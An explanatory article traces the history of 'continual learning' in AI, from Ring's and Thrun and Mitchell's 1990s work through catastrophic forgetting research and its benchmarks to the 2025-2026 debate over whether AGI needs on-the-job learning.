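# "Continual learning" in AI: the history of the term and its two senses

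## What did "continual learning" mean when researchers began using it?

"Continual learning" has two meanings in artificial intelligence. In research, it is the problem of training a neural network on changing data without it forgetting what it has already learned. In debates about when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) will arrive, it has meant, since 2025, the ability to get better at a job by doing it, often with the claim that AI lacks this ability. Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, noted a surge of interest in the subject and a growing sense that few other gaps between humans and AI are as wide. The term is more than thirty years old, and researchers in the 1990s used it in a way that doesn't exactly match either current meaning.

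### Weights, context and memory

A neural network is a large arithmetic function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network produces an output for each example, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. The weights store what the network has learned. Many of them serve more than one purpose, so changing them for one purpose can disrupt another.

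Developers of today's language models usually stop adjusting the weights before release. The weights are then frozen, meaning that use doesn't change them. Columbia Engineering, reporting on a lecture by the computer scientist Richard Zemel, likened current systems to snapshots. A frozen model can still adapt to the text it is given, which researchers call in-context learning. If a user pastes in three worked examples of an odd invoice format, the model will often handle a fourth invoice correctly without any change to its weights, but the effect ends when the text is removed. Software can prolong the effect with external memory, which consists of notes, summaries or documents stored outside the model and added to its input later.

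### Ring's agent with no final task

In his doctoral dissertation at the University of Texas at Austin, *Continual Learning in Reinforcement Environments*, Ring (1994) defined continual learning as the constant development of complex behaviours "with no final end in mind". The learner builds increasingly complicated skills from those it already has. Ring (2016) returned to this idea on his home page, asking what algorithm would let an agent go on improving if you could give it only one at the start and then had to leave it alone forever. He does not claim there to have coined the phrase, and it is safest to call his an early use.

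Ring's case for hierarchy follows from this definition. If each stage of learning is to be the foundation for the next, later skills must be able to use earlier ones as parts. An agent that learned each behaviour as a separate, flat mapping from sensations to actions could not build new behaviours from old ones.

Ring called his agent CHILD, for Continual, Hierarchical, Incremental Learning and Development. It learned by reinforcement, using rewards without a teacher to show it the correct action. Its tasks were non-Markovian, meaning that what the agent could sense at a given moment did not always determine what it should do. For example, it might have to turn left at one corridor junction and right at another that looks identical, so it would need to take into account how it got there.

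Ring's learning algorithm, Temporal Transition Hierarchies, dealt with such contradictions by growing the network. When a connection needed a high value in some circumstances and a low value in others, the algorithm added a unit that adjusted the connection using information from one step further back in time. If the new unit's own connections had the same problem, the algorithm could add units for them too. The network therefore used information from the distant past only where the task required it, and each new unit modified an existing connection. According to Ring, this made continual learning possible because the agent could amend and extend an old skill by the same process that had built it.

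On standard sequence-learning benchmarks, the algorithm learned more than a hundred times faster than competing neural networks. After CHILD solved one complicated reinforcement task, it learned similar but harder ones even faster. The second result is the one relevant to the term "continual learning", because it implies that CHILD was using what it already knew. Otherwise, the harder tasks should have taken longer.

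Researchers call this transfer: the effect of learning one task on performance at another, whether helpful or harmful. Ring made it the centre of his later restatement. Ring, in *Toward a Formal Framework for Continual Learning*, a short workshop paper of 2005, supposed that the function an agent must learn for a task *a* breaks down into a set of smaller functions, F^a, and a rule for combining them. Transfer from task *a* to task *b* is possible when the two sets overlap:

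F^a ∩ F^b ≠ ∅

He then dropped the idea of separate tasks almost entirely. The agent repeatedly fits a model to everything that has happened so far, uses the model to predict the reward a given way of behaving would bring, and changes its behaviour to raise that prediction. Each moment is potentially a new task, with the whole past as the old task, so he described continual learning as "a process of continual transfer".

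### Thrun and Mitchell's stream of tasks

Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell developed a related idea in robotics, which they called lifelong learning. They circulated the framework in 1993 and published it in a journal as *Lifelong Robot Learning* (1995). Researchers were teaching robots one task at a time, from scratch, and practice on a physical robot is slow. Thrun and Mitchell argued that a robot that meets many tasks over its life could learn once what those tasks have in common, and so need less practice for each new one. They tried two versions of this approach on a HERO-2000 mobile robot, with tasks that included navigating unknown indoor spaces and a simple find-and-fetch job.

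A companion experiment on a different robot shows roughly how large the gain was. Thrun (1994), in *A Lifelong Learning Perspective for Mobile Robot Control*, had a robot called Xavier learn to drive to a marked spot in a laboratory. Every three seconds it chose one of seven movements based on 46 sensor values. Before the navigation task began, Thrun trained separate networks to predict the sensor values after each movement. These predictions depend on the robot and the building but hold for any destination. Xavier learned to reach a fixed target in fewer than 19 attempts with the predictions and fewer than 24 without them. In a harder version, where the target moved between attempts, the figures were 25 and 35.

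That saving is modest, and it doesn't count the data used by the prediction networks, which eventually drew on 3,000 examples from about 700 earlier runs. Thrun collected nearly all of those as a by-product of other experiments, which is how the framework is meant to work. Earlier experience is worthwhile if the robot would have gathered it anyway, or if it helps with enough later tasks.

Thrun's *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?* tested whether several learning methods could tell a shoe from a pair of sunglasses after seeing one photograph of each. Some of the methods could also learn from 100 photographs each of a bottle, a hat, a hammer, a Coke can and a book. None of these showed shoes or sunglasses, so they could help only by teaching the methods what matters in general for recognising objects.

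One method for transferring that knowledge to the new task was explanation-based neural network learning, or EBNN. Thrun first trained a comparison network on pairs of pictures of the five old objects to predict whether both pictures showed the same object. He then computed how sensitive its output was to each feature of an image. A new network learning to identify the shoe was trained to match the correct labels and, as far as the examples allowed, those sensitivities. *Learning One More Thing* (Thrun and Mitchell, 1994) describes a pair of training images in which the shoe and the sunglasses lay in different places. A network trained the ordinary way relied on position to tell them apart and classified 52.5% of other images correctly, barely better than guessing. With EBNN, accuracy was 85.5%.

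Averaged over 100 runs with different images, the results in Thrun's paper were these:

| Method | Uses the five earlier objects? | Accuracy with 2 training images | Accuracy with 20 training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | No | 60.4% | 81.0% |
| Shepard's method (weighted average of stored examples) | No | 60.4% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary network training | No | 59.7% | 88.4% |
| One network for all objects | Yes | 62.1% | not available |
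| Shepard's method with a learned representation | Yes | 74.4% | 81.7% |
| Learned comparison | Yes | 75.2% | 87.3% |
| EBNN | Yes | 74.8% | 90.8% |

With two images, three of the four methods that used earlier experience gained about 15 percentage points from it, whatever the underlying technique. With twenty, the gain depended on the technique. EBNN's lead over ordinary network training had shrunk to 2.4 points, but a learned representation still added 11.2 points to Shepard's method, and the learned comparison beat the plain version of that method by 16.8. Ordinary network training, which didn't use the earlier objects, did at least as well with twenty images as either of these two methods. Thrun had measured a gain in sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves from a given amount of experience, and for neural networks most of that gain had disappeared by twenty images.

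*Lifelong Learning* (Thrun, 1995), a longer technical report on the same experiments, explains why one should expect such a gain. Suppose a learner considers *m* possible regularities (for instance, that an object stays the same object when it rotates), each of which holds for a fraction *p* of the functions it might have to learn. If *l* of them hold in all of its earlier tasks, the learner can discard every candidate function that violates them, leaving a fraction p^l of the candidates. The risk of discarding the right answer to the *n*-th task is at most p^(n−1) · m^l. With *p* = 0.01, *m* = 100, *l* = 3 and ten earlier tasks, the set shrinks a millionfold at a risk below 10⁻¹⁴. Starting from a hundred million candidates, the number of examples that guarantees an error under 1% with 90% confidence drops from about 2,062 to 687. The calculation assumes an infallible check of whether each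 regularity holds in each old task, which Thrun himself called somewhat unrealistic.

Thrun and Mitchell also raised the possibility that earlier tasks could mislead the learner, but they did not settle it. In the technical report's one small example, the learned-comparison method scored 73.3% on the shoe when Thrun gave it the book, the bottle and the hat, and 70.6% when he added the Coke can. He was reluctant to blame the can, because EBNN did not show the same drop and the difference disappeared with more shoe images. But the framework depends on the tasks being suitably related, and he listed discovering how tasks relate as a key open problem.

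### Where keeping old knowledge came in

The two programmes overlap, and the researchers knew each other's work. Ring presented continual learning at a 1995 workshop that Thrun and Mitchell helped to organise, and Thrun and Lorien Pratt later reprinted Ring's 1997 journal article on CHILD in their book *Learning to Learn*. But Ring's agent has one unbroken stream of experience and builds each skill on the last, while Thrun and Mitchell's robot learns a list of distinct tasks and carries over a sense of what to pay attention to. Ring hoped for increasingly complex behaviour, whereas Thrun and Mitchell measured how many fewer training examples the robot needed.

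Neither programme aimed to preserve old abilities. In his foreword to Thrun's *Explanation-Based Neural Network Learning*, Mitchell described lifelong learning as "using earlier learned knowledge to improve subsequent learning", and success in the experiments always meant a good score on the new task. In the shoe test, the learner could hardly have lost anything, because it still had access to all 500 older pictures. Thrun stated that the whole study assumed all data was available at all times. Similarly, he froze the robot Xavier's prediction networks before the navigation task began and stored every navigation attempt so that the robot could replay it.

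Thrun did not think the assumption could last. He wrote that storing everything is impractical when there are many tasks, and that the obvious alternative, training one network on each task in turn, may make the network quickly "forget" what it learned before. This sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new is called catastrophic forgetting. Thrun listed it as a matter for future research. Retention was therefore a condition that he explicitly assumed in order to study something else.

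Ring's case takes a little more inference, because forgetting does not come up in the dissertation's abstract or in the 2005 paper. The formal goal in Ring's later paper is telling, though. At time *t* the agent should choose the way of behaving that maximises the expected value of

∫ γ^(τ−t) R(τ) dτ, taken from *t* onwards,

where R(τ) is the reward at time τ and γ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Only the future appears in it. An agent that lost a skill it would never need again would lose nothing by this standard, whereas a test of forgetting would mark it down. Old knowledge still matters a good deal to Ring, as material. The agent refits its model to its entire history, and in simple cases every regularity it has found stays in use while new ones join it. But a skill that is open to amendment is also open to change for the worse, and nothing in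 the goal protects it for its own sake.

Some researchers were already studying forgetting as a separate subject. On the day Ring spoke at the 1995 workshop, another speaker gave a morning talk on catastrophic interference, the other common name for catastrophic forgetting, and the panel discussion that followed also covered it.

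## How did the term come to stand for the problem of forgetting?

Research on catastrophic interference is older than Ring's dissertation, and for more than two decades researchers mostly called it that rather than "continual learning". It began in 1989, when McCloskey and Cohen taught a small neural network addition in roughly the order a child might learn it, starting with the easiest sums.

### A network that learned to add

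*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the subject's first decade, describes the experiment. The network practised the 17 sums that contain a one, such as 1+1 and 9+1, until it answered all of them correctly. It then practised the 17 sums that contain a two. Its score on the ones fell to 20% within five training trials on the twos, to 1% after ten, and to zero after 15.

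People forget too, but more slowly. In an older experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and their memory of the first pairs faded gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar exercise, its memory of the first pairs again collapsed suddenly, which is why they called the effect catastrophic. Researchers had expected some disruption, but not this much. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that the many small weight changes needed for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones.

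Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) rebuilt the network in *Is There "Catastropic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* and got much the same collapse. Of 16 sums with a one, it answered 8.6 correctly on average after one pass through the sums with a two, and 2.8 after five. They then retrained it on the ones, mixed with sums containing a three. Three passes raised its score on the ones from 12.5% to 86.3%, and two more raised it to 97.5%. It relearned the ones faster than it learned the threes, which were no harder, so the weights must still have held something useful about the ones. A collapse in test scores can therefore overstate the loss of information. French adds, however, that later work found cases in which networks forgot more completely.

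The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg called the wider problem the stability-plasticity dilemma. A learner must be plastic enough to take in new things and stable enough to keep old ones. In *The Link between Brain Learning, Attention, and Consciousness*, Grossberg (1999) gave the example of a person who learns a new friend's face without suddenly forgetting their own parents' faces. He also thought some forgetting was necessary. For example, the brain has to discard old settings for controlling movement as the body grows.

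### Two weights and two tasks

A network with only two weights can show the cause of forgetting. Its output is w1·x1 + w2·x2, and both weights start at 0. Task A is a single example, with input (1, 0) and target 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Because x2 is 0, w2 has no effect, so training raises w1 to 1 and leaves w2 at 0.

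Task B has input (1, 1) and target 0, but the network outputs 1. Since both inputs are 1, gradient descent lowers both weights by equal amounts until they sum to zero, at (0.5, −0.5). This reduces the output on task A from 1 to 0.5.

The network could have solved both tasks, since the weights (1, −1) give 1 on A and 0 on B. But every pair of weights that sums to zero solves B equally well, and training on B alone stops at the nearest such pair.

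One remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the training for a new one. If the network also trains on A's example while it learns B, then whenever B's example lowers w1 below 1, A's example raises it again, so only w2 can keep falling. Training settles at (1, −1), the only point where both errors are zero.

Replay requires the developer to keep old data and process it again. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, thought this impractical for large numbers of tasks, as Thrun had. Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), keeps a record of which weights mattered. While the network learns task B, it minimises

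L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

Here L_B is the error on task B, θ_i is the current value of weight *i*, and θ*_A,i is its value after training on task A. λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. F_i estimates how sensitive the network's performance on A is to weight *i*, using a statistical measure called the Fisher information. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared the penalty to a spring that anchors each weight to its old value and is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A.

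If the measure of error is half the squared error, F_i in the example is the square of task A's input to weight *i*. So F_1 is 1, F_2 is 0, and the penalty reduces to (λ/2)(w1 − 1)². This keeps w1, the only weight that A used, at 1 and lets w2 fall to −1. Training reaches (1, −1) again, without any stored example of A.

The springs need to differ in stiffness. If they were equally stiff, with λ = 1, training would end at (2/3, −1/3), where the output is 2/3 on A and 1/3 on B, so the network would do neither task properly.

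The example makes EWC look better than it is, because task A depended on only one weight. Suppose instead that the first task had input (1, 1) and target 1, so that the network learned (0.5, 0.5), and the second had input (1, 0) and target 0. The weights (0, 1) solve both tasks, and replay would find them. EWC would miss them because it assigns a stiffness to each weight separately, while the first task depends only on the sum of the weights. With λ = 1, EWC stops at (0.25, 0.5), where the network outputs 0.75 on the first task instead of 1, and 0.25 on the second instead of 0.

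Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They made each new task by applying one new shuffle to the pixels of every image. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier shuffles. Equally stiff springs preserved the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second, as in the two-weight example. With EWC, the network learned a series of shuffles and its errors grew only modestly.

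They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, played in turn. Each game could add up to one point to an agent's total, with a full point for play at human level or better. Agents without EWC never reached a total of one, while agents with it learned several games. Replaying recent experience of each game and reserving a few weights for each also helped the agents with EWC.

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated EWC's basic result in a paper also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. In their tests on shuffled and rotated digits, EWC greatly reduced forgetting but made the network slightly worse at learning new tasks.

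### From a broad programme to a narrower one

In December 2016, when the EWC paper appeared, researchers were using "continual learning" in both a broad and a narrow sense. Kirkpatrick and colleagues defined it as "the ability to learn consecutive tasks without forgetting how to perform previously trained tasks", and they called the lack of algorithms for it a key barrier to AGI. Under this definition, a network that learned a hundred unrelated tasks and could still perform them all would qualify, even if the old tasks didn't help it learn new ones.

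That same month, the machine-learning conference NIPS held a workshop called *Continual Learning and Deep Networks*. Its organisers listed five hallmarks of continual learning, and resistance to catastrophic forgetting was only one. The others were learning at every moment with no fixed tasks, building later skills on earlier ones, using the same algorithm at every stage, and knowledge and skills that can span any length of time. This list is close to Ring's original programme, and the NIPS (2016) workshop book names Ring as an organiser. It also names Pascanu, who co-wrote the EWC paper, so the broad and narrow uses did not come from rival groups.

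The narrower use spread quickly. Kirkpatrick and colleagues applied it retroactively to tests of forgetting from 2013 and 2014, which they placed in "the continual learning literature". In March 2017, Zenke, Poole and Ganguli used the phrase in the title of *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*. Their method resembles EWC but updates its estimate of each weight's importance during training. Three months later, in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) began by complaining that models forget old problems and don't learn new ones faster for having learned them, but the method they proposed mainly addressed forgetting.

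The term "lifelong learning" also came to stand for the problem of forgetting. The review *Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks* (Parisi, Kemker and colleagues, 2018; published in a journal in 2019) gave "continual" and "lifelong" learning a single definition, which covered both acquiring new knowledge and retaining old knowledge. It cited Thrun and Mitchell to show that the challenge was long-standing, and it described forgetting as the main issue, although Thrun had set forgetting aside.

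Chen and Liu (2018) noticed the change as it happened. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, a chapter of their book on lifelong learning, they wrote that deep-learning researchers often called lifelong learning "continual learning". They added that continual-learning algorithms at the time, unlike much other work on lifelong learning, did not emphasise using old knowledge to learn new tasks better.

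The broad sense survived. Ring and Pascanu were among the organisers of a later NIPS workshop, *CL-2018* (2018). Its call for papers described forgetting as "a core issue", but its goals also included transfer between tasks, learning without clear task boundaries, and systems of fixed size, which would have to forget some things "gracefully".

Forgetting probably became central partly because it was easy to measure. A researcher could make as many tasks as needed by shuffling the pixels of MNIST digits, then count a model's mistakes on the earlier ones. It is much harder to devise an agreed test for skills that build on one another indefinitely.

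### How researchers score forgetting

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed measures that became standard. After the network finishes each task, the researcher tests it on all of them. Let R_i,j be its accuracy on task *j* after it has learned task *i*, and let T be the number of tasks. Then

average final accuracy = (1/T) · Σ R_T,i, summed over all T tasks

backward transfer = (1/(T−1)) · Σ (R_T,i − R_i,i), summed over every task except the last

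Backward transfer is the mean change in accuracy on earlier tasks, from just after the network learned each one to the end of the sequence. A large negative value means catastrophic forgetting, while a positive value means later learning improved performance on earlier tasks.

Suppose a network learns three tasks, with these accuracies:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning task 1 | 95% | not yet learned | not yet learned |
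| After learning task 2 | 80% | 93% | not yet learned |
| After learning task 3 | 60% | 85% | 94% |

Its average final accuracy is (60 + 85 + 94)/3, or about 79.7%. Accuracy has fallen by 35 points on task 1 and 8 points on task 2, so backward transfer is −21.5 points.

Neither average accuracy nor backward transfer is enough alone. A network that learned task 1 to 95% accuracy and then stopped learning would have a backward transfer of zero, which looks like perfect retention. But if it scored 10% on each of the other two tasks, its average accuracy would be only about 38%.

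Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's own results show the same thing. They used twenty tasks, each with 1,000 digits rotated by a fixed angle, and varied how many times the network went through each task's data:

| Method | Average accuracy, one pass | Backward transfer, one pass | Average accuracy, five passes | Backward transfer, five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 53% | −8 points | 43% | −40 points |
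| A separate small network for each task | 56% | 0 | 67% | 0 |
| EWC | 55% | −19 points | 61% | −11 points |
| Gradient episodic memory | 86% | +5 points | 89% | −2 points |
| One network, all tasks shuffled together | 83% | not applicable | 89% | not applicable |

Separate networks cannot forget, because training one leaves the others unchanged, but they also cannot share what they learn. After five passes, their accuracy was 22 points below that of a single network trained on everything at once. EWC did worse than separate networks in both conditions, so its success on shuffled digits did not carry over to this test, which used small networks and few examples.

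Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, gradient episodic memory, stores some examples from each old task. Before each weight change, it checks whether the change would increase the error on those examples, and if so it substitutes the closest change that would not. In the two-weight example, it would change w1 once, by a small step, and then lower only w2. Because the method allows the error on old tasks to fall, learning a new task can improve performance on earlier ones, as it did here after one pass.

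### The field's complaints about its own tests

Much of the criticism of this research has come from researchers in the field. *Continual Learning: Applications and the Road Forward* (Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues, 2023) examined 77 papers from four major conferences in 2022 and 2023. All but three limited how much old data a method could store, and most of the methods stored no raw examples. More than half of the papers never mentioned how much computation their methods required.

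Many practical problems have the opposite constraints. A company that wants to update a model often still has the old data, and it usually retrains from scratch on old and new data together. That avoids forgetting, but it is slow and expensive. Such a company would gain much more from a method that uses less computation than from one that works without old data. Verwimp and colleagues did find cases that fit the standard assumption, such as small devices that must learn locally from private data, but they objected that one kind of constraint had dominated the research.

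They also gave an example of forgetting outside the toy benchmarks. Researchers had trained a language model on news from 1969 to 2017 and then updated it on articles from 2018 and 2019. A standard measure of its prediction error fell 10% on articles from the new years and rose 5% on those from earlier years. With every year weighted equally, the update made the model worse.

Even in the standard tests, small differences in setup change the problem. A common benchmark splits the ten MNIST digits into five pairs and teaches a network one pair at a time. If the tester specifies which pair an image comes from, the network only has to choose between two digits; otherwise it has to choose among all ten. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a developer can prevent forgetting entirely in the easier version by using a separate network for each task, so the challenge there is to outperform separate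 networks by sharing knowledge between tasks.

Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification*, objected to the whole format in which a network learns to sort things into more and more categories. They acknowledged that researchers had chosen it for being simple, transparent and easy to reproduce, but argued that methods can become tailored to it. EWC, for example, keeps important weights close to their old values, assuming that the outputs will then remain acceptable. But if a robot arm has to move along the surface of a sphere to avoid a collision, even a slightly different output may take it off the surface.

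In another of their examples, a robot pushes boxes whose contents are arranged differently each time. The centre of mass can be anywhere, so there is no point where one task ends and another begins. If the robot's old behaviour was based on too few examples of some arrangement, it should change that behaviour when it learns more, even if a benchmark would count the change as forgetting. Grossberg had said something similar about the brain's control of movement. These arguments rest on worked examples rather than experiments, so they show where the standard methods could fail but not how often they do.

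A different objection is that a network can fail at continual learning without forgetting anything. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, studied whether networks remain able to learn. They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to make a long series of tasks in which a network had to tell two kinds of object apart. The network trained on one pair, was tested on new images of that pair, and moved on to the next. Later pairs were no harder on average than earlier ones, so a falling score would mean the network was getting worse at learning.

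Networks that scored up to 88% on early tasks did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse, by the 2,000th. Dohare and colleagues call this loss of plasticity. Backward transfer would not reveal the loss, because it compares a network's final accuracy on a task with its accuracy just after learning that task. Here, the accuracy just after learning fell from early tasks to later ones.

The same thing happened in a simulation of a four-legged robot learning to walk. When the friction of the floor changed every two million steps, a standard learning algorithm adapted less and less well. Performance also collapsed when the friction stayed constant, after rising for about three million steps. So a long period of training could by itself damage the network's ability to learn.

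Dohare and colleagues found that many of the network's units had become inactive and that its weights had grown. A penalty on large weights helped in many cases, but their method, continual backpropagation, did best on the ImageNet tasks. At each step it resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random starting values, which gives the network fresh units to learn with. They tested it on image classifiers and simulated robots because the study needed many training runs, which would have cost too much with large language models.

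## How did it become the name of an ability that AGI is said to need?

In 2016, Kirkpatrick and colleagues called the lack of continual-learning algorithms a key barrier to AGI, but they meant algorithms that would let a network keep its old skills. The forecasting sense comes much more from Dwarkesh Patel's June 2025 essay, *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, complained that models don't get better at a job by doing it, not that they forget their training.

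### Patel's editing assistants

Patel was arguing against the view that existing models could transform the economy even if AI progress stopped. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to build language-model tools for his podcast that would tidy up automatic transcripts, pick out clips to post, and help him write essays. These are short tasks with text as both input and output, which ought to suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten.

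The score bothered him less than the model's failure to improve on it. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. With a model, he could only rewrite the instructions. He compared this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. The teacher lets a student try once, sends her away at her first mistake, and writes notes for the next beginner, who can't learn to play just by reading them, however good they become.

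Patel considered the obvious remedies. Developers can train a model further with reinforcement learning, but they would have to build a practice environment for each small part of an editor's work, and his editors had learned without any. Models can also learn within a session. After Patel rewrote a bad paragraph himself, the suggestions for the next one improved, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, summarises long sessions, but Patel found that it would then undo an optimisation because the summary had left out the reason for it.

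He concluded that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. For instance, after six months an AI video editor would understand his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would. He saw no obvious way to add this ability to current models, but seven years seemed a long time to him, since the first GPT model had come out only seven years earlier.

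Patel also expected a huge jump in the value of AI once models had this ability. Copies of a model could pool what they learned, so a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy. He thought it might become superintelligent quite quickly, even with no further progress in algorithms.

In the essay, Patel claims that a model in use doesn't build on feedback as an employee does. His forecast of a later date for AGI also depends on two further claims, that AI can't do whole jobs without this ability and that the ability will take years to develop. His evidence is one person's experience with a handful of editing tasks, which supports the first claim much better than the other two. Most of his critics accepted the first claim and disputed the rest of his argument.

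### Would automated research close the gap sooner?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, agreed with most of the essay. In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, he wrote that their only serious disagreement was about when on-the-job learning would arrive, and he gave even odds that it would by the end of 2028. He expected AI to surpass human programmers by about early 2028 and then speed up AI research, so that an advance that seemed likely to come in 2032 would come later in 2028. The first versions could be crude. In *AI 2027*, developers retrain their model on fresh workplace data weekly, then daily, until they find a more elegant method.

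Patel answered this kind of argument six months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build a human-like learner, which people had failed to do for most of a century. One commenter replied that the automated researchers would only have to do ordinary research faster, and that they might make 5 to 15 years of progress in one to three if they could write all the code and were fairly good at interpreting experiments.

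Patel's objection is strong if AI research depends on judgement that people acquire over years in a laboratory, but much weaker if most of the work is running many experiments and keeping what works.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also expected dramatic effects from AI around 2032, but he thought Patel had overstated the difference between human learning and reinforcement learning. In his reply, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* reproduces, he guessed that people at work mostly notice when something has gone well or badly and adjust, and he thought an AI could do the same. Current models judged their own work less reliably than people did and learned less from each experience, but he regarded both as differences of degree that were already shrinking.

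Greenblatt also doubted that human-level learning had to come first. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations in a lifetime and expected AI training runs of 10^27 before long, more than 3,000 lifetimes' worth. An AI that learned as efficiently as the best humans, using a similar amount of computation, would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. He thought companies would probably automate AI research before reaching that point, by giving their models far more data and practice than a person needs. AI could then transform research while still failing Patel's video editor test.

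### Does AI need the ability at all?

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought that language models would transform the economy even if they stayed at their 2025 level and never learned on the job. Companies would build their work around what the models could do. He also thought Patel had given up too early. If a few rewritten paragraphs teach a model Patel's style, Patel could save some and supply them at the start of every session. If Claude Code keeps undoing an optimisation, a comment in the code could explain why it is there. Mowshowitz hadn't tested the code comment idea and said he didn't know whether it worked yet.

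He also argued that hardly anyone had put as much effort into fitting a model to one job as goes into training a person. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and then a residency, and many employees aren't profitable for years. Few made that investment in a model because a better one would soon replace it, but it would start to make sense if progress stalled. He was inclined to bet that on-the-job learning would come before Patel's date of 2032.

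Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that the ability Patel described "doesn't matter for the trajectory of AI progress". He thought AGI already existed. The blog post *do we need models to be continuous learners?* quotes his comparison with aviation, in which engineers are trying to turn the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a 737 and have no need to build a bird. But Lambert also expected scaling up existing systems to produce "something indistinguishable from how humans do it", as quoted in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. If so, AI would have the ability Patel wanted, and the two would disagree mainly about how hard it is to get.

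On the Big Technology Podcast on 30 July 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to Patel's words. He said that ten million Nobel-level biologists who could never absorb anything new would still make a lot of breakthroughs. He also expected the problem to be solved. Models learn from their context, and he saw no reason why the context couldn't hold 100 million words, which he put at roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. He said developers could also update the weights using what an agent had learned over many episodes. Reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, he said, and reinforcement learning had overcome it.

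Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as predicting that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. He made the prediction on the No Priors podcast, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026).

In an early 2026 interview with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei used coding to argue that AI might not need continual learning. He said programmers seldom complained that Claude hadn't spent a year at their company, because it could read the whole codebase and pick up what a new employee might take six months to learn. Patel replied that coding is unusual because a codebase is a written record of earlier work, and he didn't know how many other jobs have such a record. Amodei thought an AI editor for the podcast could learn enough from Patel's old interviews, the history of edits, listeners' reactions and asking the staff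 questions.

This is probably the most important disagreement between them, and experiments could largely settle it. It depends on how much of an experienced worker's knowledge is written down or could be learned by asking. Patel's own show provides a little evidence. In a sponsor's message accompanying *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel writes that his team uses an AI agent that suggests edits based on a file of his preferences and sends him its best clips. An advertisement is weak evidence of quality, and he still has human editors. But this setup is close to what Mowshowitz had recommended, and it is used for one of the tasks Patel had complained about.

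### How Patel's use of the term changed

The phrase caught on, and by October 2025 a keynote at the research conference CoLLAS, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, described continual learning as something researchers often call a major missing component of AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also agreed with Patel about the bottleneck on Patel's podcast.

Meanwhile, Patel's usage was shifting. In June 2025 he used the term for an outcome, a worker that improves with practice. He didn't much care which technique produced this outcome or what people called it, and he offered "test time training" as another name.

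In his December essay, Patel compared continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 had shown to be powerful in 2020 but which researchers were still improving five years later. He expected AI companies to release something called continual learning in 2026, with human-level ability perhaps another 5 to 10 years away. He doubted that the first company to make progress would dominate the market, because rivals would copy the method and the millionth AI consultant would learn little that the others hadn't. He expected that by 2030 the companies would have made significant progress on continual learning but still not have automated all knowledge work, because some other missing ability would have become apparent.

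Patel's main new argument was that the companies' spending on practice environments would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job. The companies were paying for environments in which models learned to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He accepted that a company might still prefer to teach a common skill like browser use once instead of separately for every customer. But many skills are specific to one workplace. He described a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. A developer could train a model to do this, but would then need another training project for the next laboratory's slides.

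The commenter who had defended automated research suggested considering the whole fleet of AIs. Even if one AI needed a thousand times as much data as a person to learn a new job, tens of thousands of copies could collect that data at once, so the fleet might learn the job faster than a human. This wouldn't work for everything, since a thousand copies couldn't, for example, learn to fight wars by each fighting a different one.

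By June 2026 the term had become the name of a mechanism. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel discussed continual learning "as defined as the model’s weights getting updated from deployment". He then set out the case that it might be unnecessary: if an employee takes six months to become productive, and a model can hold six months of work in its context, the model can learn the job without any change to its weights. This argument would have made no sense under his 2025 usage, because a model that learned the job that way would have been learning continually.

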